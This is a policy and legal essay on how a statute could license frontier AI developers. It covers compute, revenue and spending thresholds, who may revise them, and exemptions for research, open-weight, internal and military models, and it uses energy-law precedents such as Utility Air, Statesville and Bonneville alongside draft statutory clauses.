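That suggests a combination in which the company's license would cover security, staff and internal use, on the condition that the agency must consent to each major release. The clause in the previous section needs only small changes. "A license for that model" becomes "a license", and subsection (e) gains the power over security. Smith mentions a similar possibility, a single license that a developer gets before it starts and keeps by meeting requirements at every later stage.

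### Immature tests and entrenched incumbents

Critics of licensing say it is too early, because nobody can yet write a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. Carpenter and Ezell see the poor fit between AI testing and drug testing as perhaps the greatest obstacle, but they reply with the history of drug regulation. In 1906 Congress let the federal government remove dangerous drugs from the market but not block them beforehand. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works in 1962. Doctors and statisticians improved their methods over the same decades, partly because regulators needed them. AI regulators might likewise start with reporting and learn enough to license later. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that gradual learning is a poor plan if the worst harm comes early.

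For now, a better approach is to license what officials can already check. They don't need a mature science of evaluation to check whether a company encrypts its model files, screens its staff and keeps records of its tests. That would justify a modest license, but not a general power to refuse releases because a model is "unsafe" when neither the agency nor the applicant could say what that meant.

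The other common objection is that licensing protects incumbents. Anderljung and colleagues agree that it can and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. Belfield replies that only the richest companies can afford frontier training, so compliance would cost them a small fraction of their budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan would set the spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups. But a challenger would still face the full cost of licensing just as it became large enough to compete. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation is easier to run in an industry with few companies, so the agency may not mind this effect. A legislature could soften it by phasing in the paperwork for newly covered companies while applying the security rules at once.

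### Computation, revenue and research spending

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds that value. Under federal wage law, for example, a threshold of $500,000 in annual revenue determines which businesses must keep certain records. The quantity is nearly always a proxy that officials choose because they can measure it.

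Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier developers uses 10²⁶ and puts heavier duties on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows models becoming dangerous at 10²⁶. Supporters of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, picked the number to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The main advantage of a computation threshold is that a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

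The estimate is simple in principle. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, follows the hardware-based method in the EU's guidelines:

training computation = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The total is 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent utilization, which is below California's threshold, and 1.04 × 10²⁶ at 60 percent, which is just above it. In *Thomson*, the developers estimated the larger model's computation partly from the utilization they had measured while training the smaller one. That method is reasonable, but a company close to the threshold could choose assumptions that keep its estimate below it.

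Deciding which chips to count is harder. The Thomson models went through several stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is trained to favor those that score well. During each stage, another 32 chips ran the models that did the scoring, and the developers counted these separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other awkward cases. A developer may use one model to write training data for the next, restart a run that crashed, or try a technique that fails and discard the result. If a model keeps learning from its users, all the computation that runs it might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in a neighboring one.

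Revenue is much easier to establish, because companies already report it to investors or tax authorities. But it shows how easily a company could afford regulation, not how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product has almost no revenue, while a supermarket chain that builds no frontier models has plenty. Revenue therefore works better as a second filter than as the main test.

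Research spending is a closer measure of who is at the frontier, though it has appeared mainly in proposals. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a computing threshold, because companies' budgets change more slowly than their models. Including planned spending would cover a new laboratory before it has trained anything. Their definition of the research is weaker because it refers to the aim of building models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which would invite arguments about what a company intended and what is typical.

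A legislature could also avoid fixed quantities by covering every system within a certain distance of the best one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets that distance at 12 months for its proposed audits, while acknowledging the drawbacks. If progress slowed, last year's best score would be close to this year's, so very few systems would qualify. If progress sped up, the rule would cover many more.

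Ball and Ramakrishnan object that regulating dangerous abilities directly would give developers a reason not to look for them. This is a serious drawback while the public depends on developers' own tests.

### How a computing threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models as chips improve and companies spend more. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if the largest training run today used 10²⁶ operations, the largest in three years would use 64 times as many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. These 90 percent confidence intervals are probably too low, because the underlying database records only notable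 models. An agency that expected to license a few models a year might have to license dozens.

At the same time, the number misses some of the most capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, together with a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Such models do better when they have more computation to work with on each question. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

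effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of run-time computation

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that gets 10,000 times the usual computation at run time performs like one trained with almost 10²⁷. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the law would cover the second model but not the first. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports results consistent with this rule. On a mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts at each problem helped as much as using five times the training computation. On a programming test, increasing run-time computation a thousandfold helped slightly more than increasing training computation a hundredfold.

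The trade has limits because, as Ord notes, many techniques eventually stop improving the answers even with more computation, although developers have been raising that limit quickly. He wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that larger training runs were disappointing their developers, but his argument doesn't depend on training having stalled.

Whether a training threshold can count the extra computation depends on where it goes. If it goes into reinforcement learning or into producing data for the next model, a legislature can count it by defining training broadly, and California's law already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Run-time computation poses a different problem because it comes after the licensing decision, varies from one question to the next and is partly up to the customer. Ord argues that training thresholds identify dangerous objects, whereas a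 threshold that included run-time computation would have to identify dangerous uses.

He suggests covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also models above a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, if they have had the later training needed to reason at length. He admits that this is more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also be expensive to run. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that by July 2025 nearly every frontier company had copied OpenAI's approach. The lower threshold could therefore become the real one for most new models, and far more of them would exceed it.

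Expert opinion is little help in choosing a threshold. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include one. Three of these thresholds mark where licensing or monitoring should begin, and they range from 10²² to 10²⁵, a thousandfold difference.

### Who may move the number

Any threshold will become outdated, so the statute has to specify who can change it. The EU's AI Act allows updates but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes, contains no formula for making them. Under California's law, a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them. If a federal statute set a threshold without specifying who could change it, the agency would probably have to keep it, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered.

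The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or substantially modify a large source of pollution, meaning one that emits at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons for some kinds of plant. Sources that emit at least 100 tons a year also need a separate operating permit. These thresholds suit pollutants such as sulfur dioxide. Carbon dioxide is emitted in far larger quantities, so once the EPA decided that greenhouse gases counted, the same thresholds would have covered office buildings and shops. The EPA estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sources needing operating permits from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million. It therefore announced a threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases.

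In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the EPA, like any agency, could not replace a clear number in a statute with one it found more practical. The EPA did not have to process the millions of permits, however, because the Court also concluded that greenhouse gases alone didn't trigger the permit requirement. It let the EPA limit those gases at plants that already needed a permit for other pollutants. The agency lost little coverage, since those plants produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with 86 percent for the plants its own plan would have covered.

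The Court could avoid the absurd result by reading "air pollutant" more narrowly, but an AI agency might not have that option. If a statute required a license for every model above 10²⁶ operations, there would be no narrower reading available, and the agency would have to process every application until Congress amended the law.

*FPC v. Texaco* (1974) concerned an agency that tried to stop checking small companies that the law still covered. Since the *Phillips* decision, the FPC had been responsible for the prices of thousands of gas producers. In 1971 it defined small producers as those selling no more than 10 billion cubic feet a year to the interstate market. It stopped reviewing their prices directly and planned instead to examine what pipelines and large producers paid for their gas. The Supreme Court accepted indirect regulation in principle. But the Natural Gas Act required all prices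 within the FPC's jurisdiction to be just and reasonable, and the commission had not shown how its plan would ensure this. The market price could not be the final test, because Congress had passed the Act believing that the market could not be trusted to set fair prices, and the FPC could not overrule that judgment for part of the industry.

So an agency can usually simplify procedures for small companies, but it can't release them from a duty that the statute imposes on everyone. If an AI law requires every licensed developer to protect its models against theft, the agency could accept a two-page security plan from a small developer, but it could not treat competition or the developer's fear of bad publicity as enough protection.

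The third case shows how much can depend on a number's definition. Under a 1978 law, electric utilities must buy power on favorable terms from small renewable plants with a "power production capacity" of no more than 80 megawatts. Broadview Solar planned a plant in Montana with panels that could generate 160 megawatts and a battery that could supply 50. Both produce direct current, which must be converted to alternating current for the grid, and the plant's inverters could convert at most 80 megawatts at a time. The company could therefore argue that the plant's capacity was 80 megawatts, while the utility that would have to buy the power said it was 160.

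Since 1981, FERC had measured plants by the power they send to the grid. It departed from that practice in September 2020 and rejected Broadview's application, then reversed itself and approved the application in March 2021. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the approval in 2023 because it found FERC's reading reasonable. A year later the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes and sent the case back. In the latest ruling, *Solar Energy Industries Association v. FERC* (2025), the D.C. Circuit again sided with Broadview, this time deciding for itself that the limit refers to the usable power the whole plant can deliver, not what one component can generate. Bloomberg Law's *FERC's Solar Facility Status Order Survives Revived Challenge* (2025) reports that the panel was split.

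It took five years to learn what "80 megawatts" meant, because Congress didn't say where to measure a plant's output. Congress had been more careful about another way around the limit, which was to divide a large plant into several small ones. It counted all facilities "at the same site" together and left FERC to determine what a site was.

The same question arises for training computation. A developer's clusters may perform 160 units of work, of which 80 go into the finished model and the rest into failed experiments and training data. Both figures are honest measurements. The following clause picks one and also says who may change the threshold:

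> (a) The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations. (b) The agency may raise the threshold by rule, but must keep it low enough to cover every model that matches the best model of 12 months earlier. (c) The agency may lower the threshold by rule, to no less than 10²⁵ operations, if it publishes evidence that models below the current threshold can cause catastrophic harm. (d) The count for a model includes all operations used to train it, at any stage, and to produce or score its training data. It excludes runs whose results the developer discarded.

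The 12-month test in (b) only limits the agency's authority, so a slowdown in AI progress would not suddenly free companies from the law. The agency needs evidence to lower the threshold because that brings new companies under the law, while raising it only releases some. The rule on discarded runs could have been the opposite, but the text has to include one. "Catastrophic harm" would need its own definition.

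### Four developers and two designs

Design A requires a license from any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. California uses the same test to identify large developers. Design B uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test, which covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. All four companies are invented.

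| Company | Largest training run (operations) | Annual revenue | AI research budget | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 3 × 10²⁷ | $40 billion | $15 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Quill | 4 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | $2.5 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Tamar | 5 × 10²⁵ | $700 million | $600 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Harbor Bank | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $60 billion | $300 million | Covered | Not covered |

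Northgate is an established AI company and needs a license under either design. It might try to avoid Design B by splitting its research among 16 subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to recognize this as evasion, as they do in banking and labor law, and with so few companies at the frontier, such a large split would be obvious. But their sample wording covers "an individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates. Adding affiliates to the wording would be safer than relying on a judge.

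Quill has rich investors but nothing to sell yet. Design A exempts it because it has hardly any revenue, even though its model used four times the threshold. This is a serious mistake if the license is meant to prevent the theft of powerful models. A drafter could drop the revenue test for the security rules and keep it for the more expensive duties.

Harbor Bank trained one model to answer customers' questions and detect fraud. Northgate's largest run was 25 times bigger, so the bank is far from the frontier, but Design A covers it because the 10²⁶ threshold is out of date and banks have large revenues. After *Utility Air*, the agency couldn't simply exempt the bank. The clause above would let the agency raise the threshold to 2 × 10²⁶ if the bank's model is worse than the best model of a year ago.

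Tamar is the difficult case. It trains fairly small models and gives them a lot of computation at run time. By Ord's rule, a thousandfold increase in run-time computation makes its model perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, twice Northgate's figure. Northgate can do the same with its own models, so Tamar isn't necessarily ahead. If Tamar also used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to produce training data, subsection (d) would count them, bringing its total to 1.3 × 10²⁶, and Design A would cover the company. Design A would still not cover Tamar if those operations had gone into experiments that it discarded.

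Design B doesn't cover Tamar either way. Lowering the spending threshold to $500 million would cover it, along with any other company that spends as much on less capable models. The legislature could instead let the agency designate a named company after a hearing, whatever its budget. The EU's AI Act contains a similar power for models below its computing threshold. Designation would cover Tamar only after someone in the government noticed what its models could do.

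## Writing exemptions by activity and by type of developer

A threshold exempts anyone who falls below a set number. Most licensing laws also exempt some people and activities regardless of size, such as universities, armies or experiments. Legislators usually have one of four reasons for these exemptions, and each reason depends on facts that may change after the law passes.

| Reason for the exemption | Example from energy law | When the reason fails |
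|---|---|---|
| The activity is harmless | Reactors said to be too small to matter | Nobody checks the claim, or the activity grows |
| Lawmakers trust the actor | Public power companies and cooperatives | The actor does the same business as everyone else |
| Another authority is in charge | Military reactors | That authority looks for different dangers, or for none |
| The burden is too heavy | Small gas producers | The small firms grow, or together supply much of the market |

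Thresholds, covered in the previous section, are the main way to limit burden. Research exemptions usually exist both because experiments are small and because full regulation might stifle them. Drafters can no longer count on courts to read exemptions narrowly, so they have to write the limits into the text.

### Commercial reactors with research licenses

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 offered two kinds of license for power reactors. Section 103 covered commercial reactors, and section 104(b) covered reactors used in research and development "leading to the demonstration of the practical value of such facilities". Both licenses involved a safety review, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, had to keep its rules for research reactors to the minimum that safety and security allowed. The AEC also had to ask the Attorney General whether a commercial license would harm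 competition, but didn't have to do so for a research license.

The AEC could not issue commercial licenses for a type of reactor until it had found in writing that the type had practical value. For more than a decade it made no such finding for power reactors, so utilities applied for research licenses instead. An opinion by Edgerton (1960), a federal appeals judge, concerns a power reactor that received its construction permit in August 1956.

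Tamm (1969), in *Cities of Statesville v. Atomic Energy Commission*, set out the AEC's reasons for declining to find that reactors had practical value. In January 1966 the commission had decided that a reactor had practical value only if it could compete on cost with conventional power plants. The reactors then running produced up to about 200 megawatts and could not compete. Utilities were already ordering plants of more than 600 megawatts, but the AEC first wanted to see results from some of 400 to 500 megawatts, and nobody had finished building those. Two years later two of them had operating licenses, but the AEC still declined to make the finding.

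By then the experimental reactors had grown into a commercial industry. The AEC's chairman said nuclear plants made up more than half of the new steam-driven capacity utilities had announced in 1966 and 1967. Duke Power was spending an estimated $341 million on three reactors that would raise its generating capacity by about 40 percent. Duke and another company, Vermont Yankee, planned to sell the electricity from their reactors for 40 years.

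Eleven North Carolina towns and a group of municipal utilities in Massachusetts argued that these were commercial plants. They wanted a share in the plants, or at least power on fair terms, and were not trying to stop construction. Only a commercial license would trigger the antitrust check. They thought the AEC was delaying that check until it would be too late to prevent the harm.

The D.C. Circuit sided with the AEC in 1969. Judge Edward Tamm wrote that practical value was a question for experts and noted that some large utilities were still investing in oil-fired plants. He also held that the AEC had no power to consider competition before it issued a research license. But when the finished plants applied for permission to operate, the AEC would have to ask again whether they had become commercial. In a separate opinion by Harold Leventhal, three of the nine judges called this the key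 ruling.

The AEC's caution was economically reasonable, because the utilities' orders rested on cost forecasts, some of which already looked too optimistic. But the arrangement was a poor way to end an exemption, because the commission decided when research was over, had no deadline and lost nothing by waiting. It had even told Congress that the line between the two licenses was somewhat arbitrary, and that the original reasons for it had faded because nuclear fuel was no longer scarce.

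Congress responded in December 1970 by abolishing the practical-value finding, so that new commercial plants would need commercial licenses, and by requiring an antitrust review of them. Plants that already had research permits could keep that status when their owners applied for operating licenses, although anyone who had raised the antitrust question in time could still request a review. Three reactors in Florida received operating licenses under section 104(b) between 1972 and 1976, according to a later D.C. Circuit opinion. Nobody had requested an antitrust inquiry for them, and the commission held none.

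A research exemption should end with an event that outsiders can see, such as the first sale to a customer. If it ends only when the agency makes a finding, the agency can extend the exemption by postponing that finding. A legislature that closes the exemption late will also have to deal with companies that have already built projects relying on it.

### Public power companies in the California crisis

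The Federal Power Act of 1935 is the electricity counterpart of the Natural Gas Act. Section 201(f) exempts the federal government, the states, and their subdivisions, agencies and wholly owned companies from the part of the Act that regulates wholesale power, except where a provision "makes specific reference" to them. Since 1967 federal regulators have also treated most rural electric cooperatives as exempt. (Confusingly, the Act calls the private companies it does regulate "public utilities".) The usual argument for these exemptions is that the sellers answer to voters or members instead of shareholders, though the Senate in 1935 also wanted to avoid interfering with the states.

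In the 1990s California set up wholesale electricity auctions in which every seller received the highest bid needed to meet demand in a given hour. Suppose a town's power station bid $50 for a unit of electricity, and the last seller needed, a private company, bid $300. Both received $300. From June 2000, prices were at times three or four times those of earlier years. FERC decided that they were unreasonable and began calculating refunds. If it decided that a fair price in this example was $100, each seller would have been overpaid by $200 per unit.

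Public bodies had made nearly 30 percent of the sales. In March 2001 FERC said it had no authority to order them to pay refunds, but in July it reversed its position. It argued that it had power over the sales, whoever the seller was, because they took place in a market that operated under FERC's rules. Two commissioners dissented and called this a "breathtaking conclusion".

In *Bonneville Power Administration v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that FERC could not order refunds from government bodies such as Bonneville, a federal agency that sells power in the Northwest. Section 201(f) exempts government bodies from any provision that doesn't specifically mention them, and the refund provision mentions only "public utilities." FERC relied on the Act's general grant of authority over wholesale sales, but the court held that a specific provision prevails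 over a general one, because otherwise section 201(f) would have no effect.

FERC also argued that the public sellers had waived their exemption by joining the market. The court answered that only Congress can give an agency jurisdiction, and the parties cannot do so by consent. FERC had said the same in 1998, when it refused to regulate a government-owned power seller that had asked to be regulated.

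In the example, the private company had to refund its $200, but the town did not. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported an estimate that government-run utilities owed California $1 billion, including some disputed sales. Congress had amended the Act in August 2005, a month before the decision, but too late to cover sales made during the crisis. FERC can now order refunds from public bodies for short-term sales in organized markets if the sales break market rules. Small public sellers and cooperatives remain exempt.

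FERC then "reset" the crisis prices to a reasonable level without ordering the exempt sellers to pay. The sellers challenged this in the Ninth Circuit in *Modesto Irrigation District, et al v. FERC*. According to Utility Dive, FERC won by two votes to one, and California's big private utilities and the state then sued for damages, so the exemption led to years of litigation over refunds.

The auction overpaid every seller, so nobody had to show that a public seller had behaved badly. That is a problem for any AI law that exempts developers because they are trusted. Suppose a national laboratory sells access to a frontier model alongside licensed companies, and researchers discover a dangerous flaw in all the models. The agency could order the companies to withdraw theirs, but if the statute said that it did not apply to federal bodies, the laboratory could keep selling access. The statute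 should list the duties that still bind exempt developers, such as reporting incidents and obeying stop orders, and name those developers in each provision. It should also let them opt in to licensing, because after *Bonneville* an exempt laboratory that wanted a license to reassure its customers probably couldn't get one otherwise.

### Small reactors and the routes around the NRC

In December 2024, Texas, Utah and a start-up called Last Energy sued the NRC in federal court in Texas. By April 2025, Louisiana, Florida, Arizona's legislature and two more reactor companies, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, had joined them. The plaintiffs wanted the court to strike down a 1956 rule that requires a license for nearly every reactor, even Texas A&M University's five-watt reactor.

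The Atomic Energy Act requires a license for a "utilization facility". It defines this as equipment that the commission has determined by rule can use enough nuclear material to matter for national defense or security, or can use it in a way that affects public health and safety. The State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025) points out that the earlier Act of 1946 covered "any equipment or device" capable of using such material, and that Congress narrowed the definition in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission welcomed the change because it saw no need to license "certain small reactors". Two years later, it wrote a rule that didn't exempt them and didn't explain why.

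That argument is strong for a five-watt reactor but weaker for a 20-megawatt power plant. According to the complaint, Last Energy's twelve-inch steel walls leave "no credible mode of radioactive release", even in a meltdown. That may be true, but one purpose of a license review is to check such claims. A company that can exempt itself by asserting that its product is harmless avoids the only procedure for checking whether it is. The plaintiffs anticipated this objection, arguing that the NRC would still control the fuel and the states could regulate the plants.

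No court ruled on any of this. Bloomberg Law's *Red States’ Suit Over Nuclear Reactor License Costs Put on Hold* (2025) reports that a judge put the case on hold in May 2025. Florida and Last Energy also petitioned the NRC to declare the company's reactors exempt, according to The State AG Report's *FL AG Energized About Reducing Regulatory Burdens On Nuclear Reactors*. But Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026) says the original state plaintiffs later asked to leave the suit and Last Energy applied for an NRC construction permit on October 20, 2026.

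The three companies settled on December 1, leaving the 1956 rule in place. According to secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), an automated summary of Deep Fission's securities filing, the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again but may challenge future NRC actions. In return, the NRC promised to work in good faith with Deep Fission on a way to license its reactor, though no court can enforce that promise.

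In both nuclear disputes, Congress made the boundary depend on a finding by the AEC but set no deadline for it. The AEC made neither finding, so the research license lasted too long and the exemption for small reactors never existed.

Meanwhile the companies had found another regulator, the Energy Department. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't require an NRC license for reactors that a company runs "under contract with and for the account of" the department. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which led to a pilot program for test reactors under the department's supervision. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. The first did so on June 4, according to Haughey's *Idaho's High Desert Becomes Hot Spot for Nuclear Power Revolution* (2026), and a fourth followed in July. In October the department approved the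 safety analysis for Last Energy's pilot reactor, leaving one more review before startup (World Nuclear News, *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis*, 2026).

The NRC still licenses commercial plants, but the line between commercial and test reactors is hard to draw. A 1974 law requires an NRC license for new Energy Department reactors that serve to demonstrate a design's "suitability for commercial application". The department calls the pilots test reactors, but it also presents the program as a way to speed up commercial licensing, and the companies pay all the costs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis*. Last Energy says its pilot has the same core as its commercial design. Half a century after *Statesville*, companies are again using a research category for reactors they intend to sell.

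The Act also exempts reactors that the Defense Department acquires for military purposes. Another of the May 2025 orders directs the Army to have a reactor, which it would regulate itself, running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028. A third directs the NRC to speed up approval of designs that the Defense or Energy Department has tested, and not to revisit risks that they have already addressed. An approval outside the NRC can therefore affect a later commercial license. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a proposed overhaul of the NRC's own rules.

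Whether this division of labor is reasonable depends on what the other regulators check. The Energy Department was working toward a date the president had chosen, and criticality shows only that a chain reaction can sustain itself. In The New Republic's *Donald Trump Is Going Nuclear*, the retired nuclear policy expert Paul Dickman says he could achieve criticality in a fish tank. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An AI statute that defers to another authority should name that authority, state which dangers the authority must review, and restore the license requirement if no review takes place.

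### Academic research

The EU's AI Act doesn't license frontier developers, but it needed many of the same exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption isn't limited to universities, so a large AI company could claim it for a model used only to design better models, even if that model was the most capable in the world. The word "sole" is the main safeguard, since a single paying customer would end the exemption.

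Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but adds that "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." A similar limit would have helped the towns in *Statesville*, because a reactor that supplies paying customers for 40 years is operating in real-world conditions.

New York's legislature wrote an exemption that depended on both the type of developer and the activity. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent that such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research". A university that sold access to its model would lose the exemption for that part of its work.

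A company could still use a university as a shield. It might pay for the chips and the staff, let the university train the model and take an exclusive license to use it. The New York bill partly anticipated this, because a company that acquired the full intellectual property rights to a model became its developer. But if the university kept even a small part of the rights, the transfer would not be full. A safer clause would look at who benefits:

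> A university does not need a license to use a frontier model for teaching or research. The exemption ends if the university lets anyone else use the model commercially, or gives a sponsor access to it in return for money, staff or computing power. The agency may withdraw the exemption from a university that does not protect the model's files against theft.

Because the agency can withdraw the exemption, the university must maintain good security to keep it. The Administrative Procedure Act counts a statutory exemption as a license, so the agency would probably have to give the university written notice and a chance to fix any security problem before withdrawing the exemption, unless public safety required faster action.

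The licensing clause drafted earlier would place little burden on most academics, because it lets developers train and test models without a license, and a professor who studies another developer's model does not need one. The Constitution may also require some protection for research. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment protects AI research in universities and probably, to a lesser degree, in companies.

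### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Supporters of an exemption point out that publication lets outsiders inspect a model and lets small companies build on it without depending on a few suppliers. Many open developers also have no income from their models to pay for compliance.

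Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", the Act's category for the most capable models, which normally includes those above its computing threshold.

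Exempting open-weight developers from paperwork makes sense because they have already published much of what it would contain. Exempting them from a license, however, would let a developer whose model had failed the agency's tests avoid needing the agency's consent by publishing the files. License conditions and the power to revoke would then be useless, because nobody can recall the copies. A legislature could exempt open developers from fees and most paperwork, but any security test has to come before publication.

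An exemption from the license itself makes more sense once a capability is already public:

> A developer does not need a license to publish a model's files if it shows that the files of an equally capable model have been freely available for at least 12 months. The agency shall accept or reject the developer's evidence within 60 days.

One more copy of a widely available capability adds little danger. The agency has a deadline because of the Atomic Energy Commission's long wait. If the agency misses it, the developer can ask a court to order a decision but can't publish in the meantime. That rule favors safety over speed, and a legislature more worried about delay could let the developer go ahead after 60 days. Users who only download and run the model should not need a license, because otherwise the agency would have millions of applicants.

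### Internal use

Only the preamble of the EU Act mentions internal use, and the preamble guides judges but isn't binding by itself. Recital 97 says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant duties. A company that kept a frontier model in-house would argue about how the recital fits with the Act's binding articles, most of which concern products that reach the market.

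California's law defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so internal use isn't deployment. Large developers must still describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and must send the state's emergency office "a summary of any assessment" of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The Federal Power Act placed no such reporting duty on the public sellers it exempted. The weakness of California's duty is that the developer makes the assessment and officials see only a summary.

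The clause drafted earlier requires a license for internal use but suggested that a legislature could reverse this and keep the same definition. That would be a mistake. The definition covers use by the developer, "its affiliates or its contractors", and was deliberately broad so that companies couldn't avoid a duty by moving the work elsewhere. In an exemption, the same words would let a developer share an unlicensed model with every contractor it hired, or sell a customer a small stake and call the customer an affiliate. A legislature that wants to exempt internal use could write this instead:

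> A developer does not need a license to let its own employees use a frontier model on its own premises and systems. The developer must notify the agency within 15 days of the first such use and report any theft, attempted theft or loss of control of the model. The exemption does not apply if the developer, or any company under common control with it, uses the model to provide a product or service to others.

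The first sentence defines the developer narrowly because it grants a privilege. The last sentence covers the whole corporate group, so that a company can't put the model in a research subsidiary and sell the results through a sister company. "Provide a product or service" would still cause arguments. If the model only writes software that the company later sells, some officials would say the model helps to provide a product, and others would say the product is the software, not the model. The drafter should choose one answer. I would exclude that use from the exemption only if the legislature is prepared to license nearly every large developer's internal model, since large developers all use their internal models to write code.

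### Defense

Article 2(3) of the EU Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organization is involved. It does so because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. The word "exclusively" means a company can't exempt a commercial system by finding one military customer. According to the preamble, a military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily. But Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, while the research exemption mentions both systems and models, so a developer that trains a general-purpose model solely for an army can't be sure which rules apply to the model itself.

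California instead excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers therefore don't have to plan for harm from that activity, but they remain subject to the law.

If a federal licensing statute exempts defense work, a developer could train one model for both the Pentagon and the public and claim the exemption for the whole project. The Atomic Energy Act is a useful precedent, because its exemption for military reactors covers a contractor only when the contractor acts "under contract with and for the account of" the Defense Department. An AI exemption could likewise cover one use under one contract and expire with that contract. The developer would still need a license to offer the model to anyone else, and it would have to protect the model's files from theft throughout, since a stolen military model is at least as dangerous as a stolen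 commercial one.

Secrecy may prevent the licensing agency from seeing what the military does with a model, so the statute should require the Defense Department to do its own safety review before using one and to report the result, in classified form if necessary, to the congressional committees that oversee the department. Without that requirement, a model could be exempted on the assumption that another authority was checking it when nobody was.

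## Dividing authority between the federal government and the states

A legislature that exempts a developer from a federal license may be counting on a state to regulate it instead. That works only if the state has the power to do so. For eight years after 1927, neither the states nor any federal agency could regulate the price of electricity sold wholesale across a state line.

### The Attleboro gap

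In 1917 the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company of Providence, Rhode Island, agreed to supply a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts, with all its electricity for 20 years at a special rate. The Attleboro company then dismantled its own power plant. Generating costs rose, and by 1924 Narragansett was losing money on the contract. Rhode Island's utility commission feared that Narragansett's more than 70,000 other customers would suffer, so it approved a higher rate for the Attleboro company alone.

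The U.S. Supreme Court's *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927) struck down Rhode Island's new rate for electricity sold wholesale to a Massachusetts company. States could regulate what households paid for gas or power, even if it came from another state, because that was a local matter. But a wholesale rate between companies in two states was a national matter that only Congress could regulate, and a state that set one placed a "direct burden" on interstate commerce. The Court pointed out that if Rhode Island could raise the rate to help its residents, Massachusetts could lower it to help its own.

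Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, noting that Attleboro took less than 3 percent of Narragansett's electricity and that Congress had passed no law on this or any related subject. The majority didn't think these points mattered. Quoting an earlier gas case, it said that the national interest could require uniformity "even though it be the uniformity of governmental non-action". In other words, no regulation might be better than different regulation by two states.

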